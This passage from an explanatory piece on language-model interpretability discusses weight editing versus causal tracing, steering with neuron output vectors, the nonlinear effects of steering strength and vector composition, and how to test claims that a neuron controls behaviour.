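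Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that the model builds up in others. Tracing shows where a running model carries a fact, whereas editing shows where a change would alter the answer, so success at editing a layer is not evidence that the layer held the fact. They admitted that such an override would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers makes it less surprising. If later layers read a vector in much the same way wherever it enters, edits in many places should be able to override a fact.

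The study covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later work has edited models for other purposes. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra made a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by editing its weights directly. Astra found that the model often got stuck repeating itself, made short pairs of texts with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction that isolates repetition. It then edited the MLP output weights at chosen locations in the model. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations.

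One can see how a weight edit does this by adding to an output matrix $W$ the product of a direction $v$ and a list of numbers $s$:

$$(W + v s^T)\,a = Wa + (s \cdot a)\,v$$

The edit adds some amount of $v$ to the layer's usual output. It adds $s_i v$ to the output vector of each neuron $i$, so a single edit can change every output vector in the layer. Astra's success shows that a well-chosen edit can fix a specific fault. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because edits at other locations might have worked too.

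### Steering with a neuron's output vector

An engineer can also add a neuron's output vector to the stream directly, whether or not the neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, even though the vectors need no extra training or labelled examples.

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of steering language models and found that even simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders. Matching a sparse autoencoder at steering is therefore less impressive than matching finetuning or a well-written prompt.

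Steering also adds the neuron's vector regardless of context, whereas the neuron normally adds it only in certain contexts. Good results therefore show that the vector is useful for changing the output, but they are little evidence about the neuron's ordinary job, which includes controlling when and how strongly the vector is added. It is also a mistake to choose a unit for steering by looking only at the inputs that activate it. The imaginary "jaguar" neuron would detect its word perfectly and still be a poor way to get a model to write about cats. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the inputs that activate a feature don't fully describe its effect on the output, and that autoencoder features steer well if researchers select the right ones.

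*Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) ran the J-lens in reverse on Qwen3-1.7B to derive a steering vector from a few tokens related to a concept. This worked very well for simple behaviours such as answering in capitals, but it was brittle and prone to hallucination when a few words could not capture the behaviour. An auditor concerned about deception should expect the same difficulty.

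### One direction, several behaviours

Most of these methods assume that a direction means the same thing at every strength, and that adding two directions combines their meanings. Hewitt tested both assumptions in November 2026. Under the first, which Chris Olah called "intensity as scaling", adding more of a vector for negative sentiment should make a reply more negative. Under the second, "composition as addition", adding a vector for feedback to a vector for informal style should produce informal feedback.

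Hewitt trained a vector that steered a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Two of Hewitt's other vectors each steered the model toward their own task, but adding them together steered it toward an unrelated third task.

The earlier example with two ambiguous neurons helps explain the second result. In that example, adding the pattern for a car to the pattern for a teapot gives the pattern for a cat. A single layer of ReLU units can decode the three patterns as three unrelated things, and a language model has many layers.

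An engineer who tests a vector at one strength can't assume that half the strength will have half the effect. For each neuron, the *Neuron Persona Library* records the largest strength that left the reply coherent, so half that strength might produce a different persona or none. Ablation has the same problem. Removing 1.2 of $A$ from a stream that contains 3 leaves 1.8, and if later layers treat 1.8 as a different signal, the model will do something else instead of less of the same thing.

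The experiments don't undermine the evidence that many directions behave simply over the range that models normally use. Hewitt grants that steering by addition and simple linear classifiers both work well. The vectors in these experiments were also optimised to produce exactly this behaviour, and a search through thousands of dimensions can find very unusual inputs, like the "fooling" images for image neurons.

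Hewitt replies that vectors found by optimisation steer better than the usual alternatives, and that anyone who dismisses them as unnatural should say what "natural" means. For a neuron, it can reasonably mean using the output vector fixed in training at the activations that ordinary text produces. We can then test whether the vector's effect stays the same throughout that range. Hewitt's result makes this test necessary because we can no longer safely assume that one vector has one meaning, though we can't estimate from it how many neurons would pass.

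### Justifying a claim of control

An engineer should first report how often the intervention changes the behaviour, at several strengths, and how often a random change of the same size does so. Having an effect is also different from having a function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes some connections that only made the model's output worse, so an intervention can reveal an effect that training did not select for.

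The engineer then has to check for side effects on every known trigger, including those for both positive and negative activations if the neuron is gated. Most of these side effects will be hard to see in an average over ordinary text. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000 and ablating it doubles the loss on those tokens, the average loss over all tokens rises by about 0.01%. The evaluation has to include enough text containing each trigger to measure the damage separately.

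A test of control also needs inputs that played no part in choosing the unit. Benson's map comes with prompts "chosen to make the neuron's influence visible", which is reasonable for a demonstration. But if pushing a neuron changed the answer on only 1% of prompts, someone who tried 1,000 would still find about ten striking examples. Testing whether a neuron controls what a model says about territory requires a list of regions and questions fixed in advance, preferably in several languages.

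Whether a change lasts matters most to a developer who plans to release or update the model. Steering works only while someone applies it at every step, whereas an edit to the weights stays until further training, or anyone with a copy of the weights, undoes it. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning tends to reuse neurons for their existing functions, which is encouraging, but a neuron could keep its function while another route to the same behaviour grew stronger. A developer can test for this by finetuning some copies of the edited model on ordinary text and others on a few examples of the unwanted behaviour. If ten examples bring the behaviour back, but a model that never had it needs thousands to learn it, the edit probably blocked one route and left the rest of the mechanism in place.
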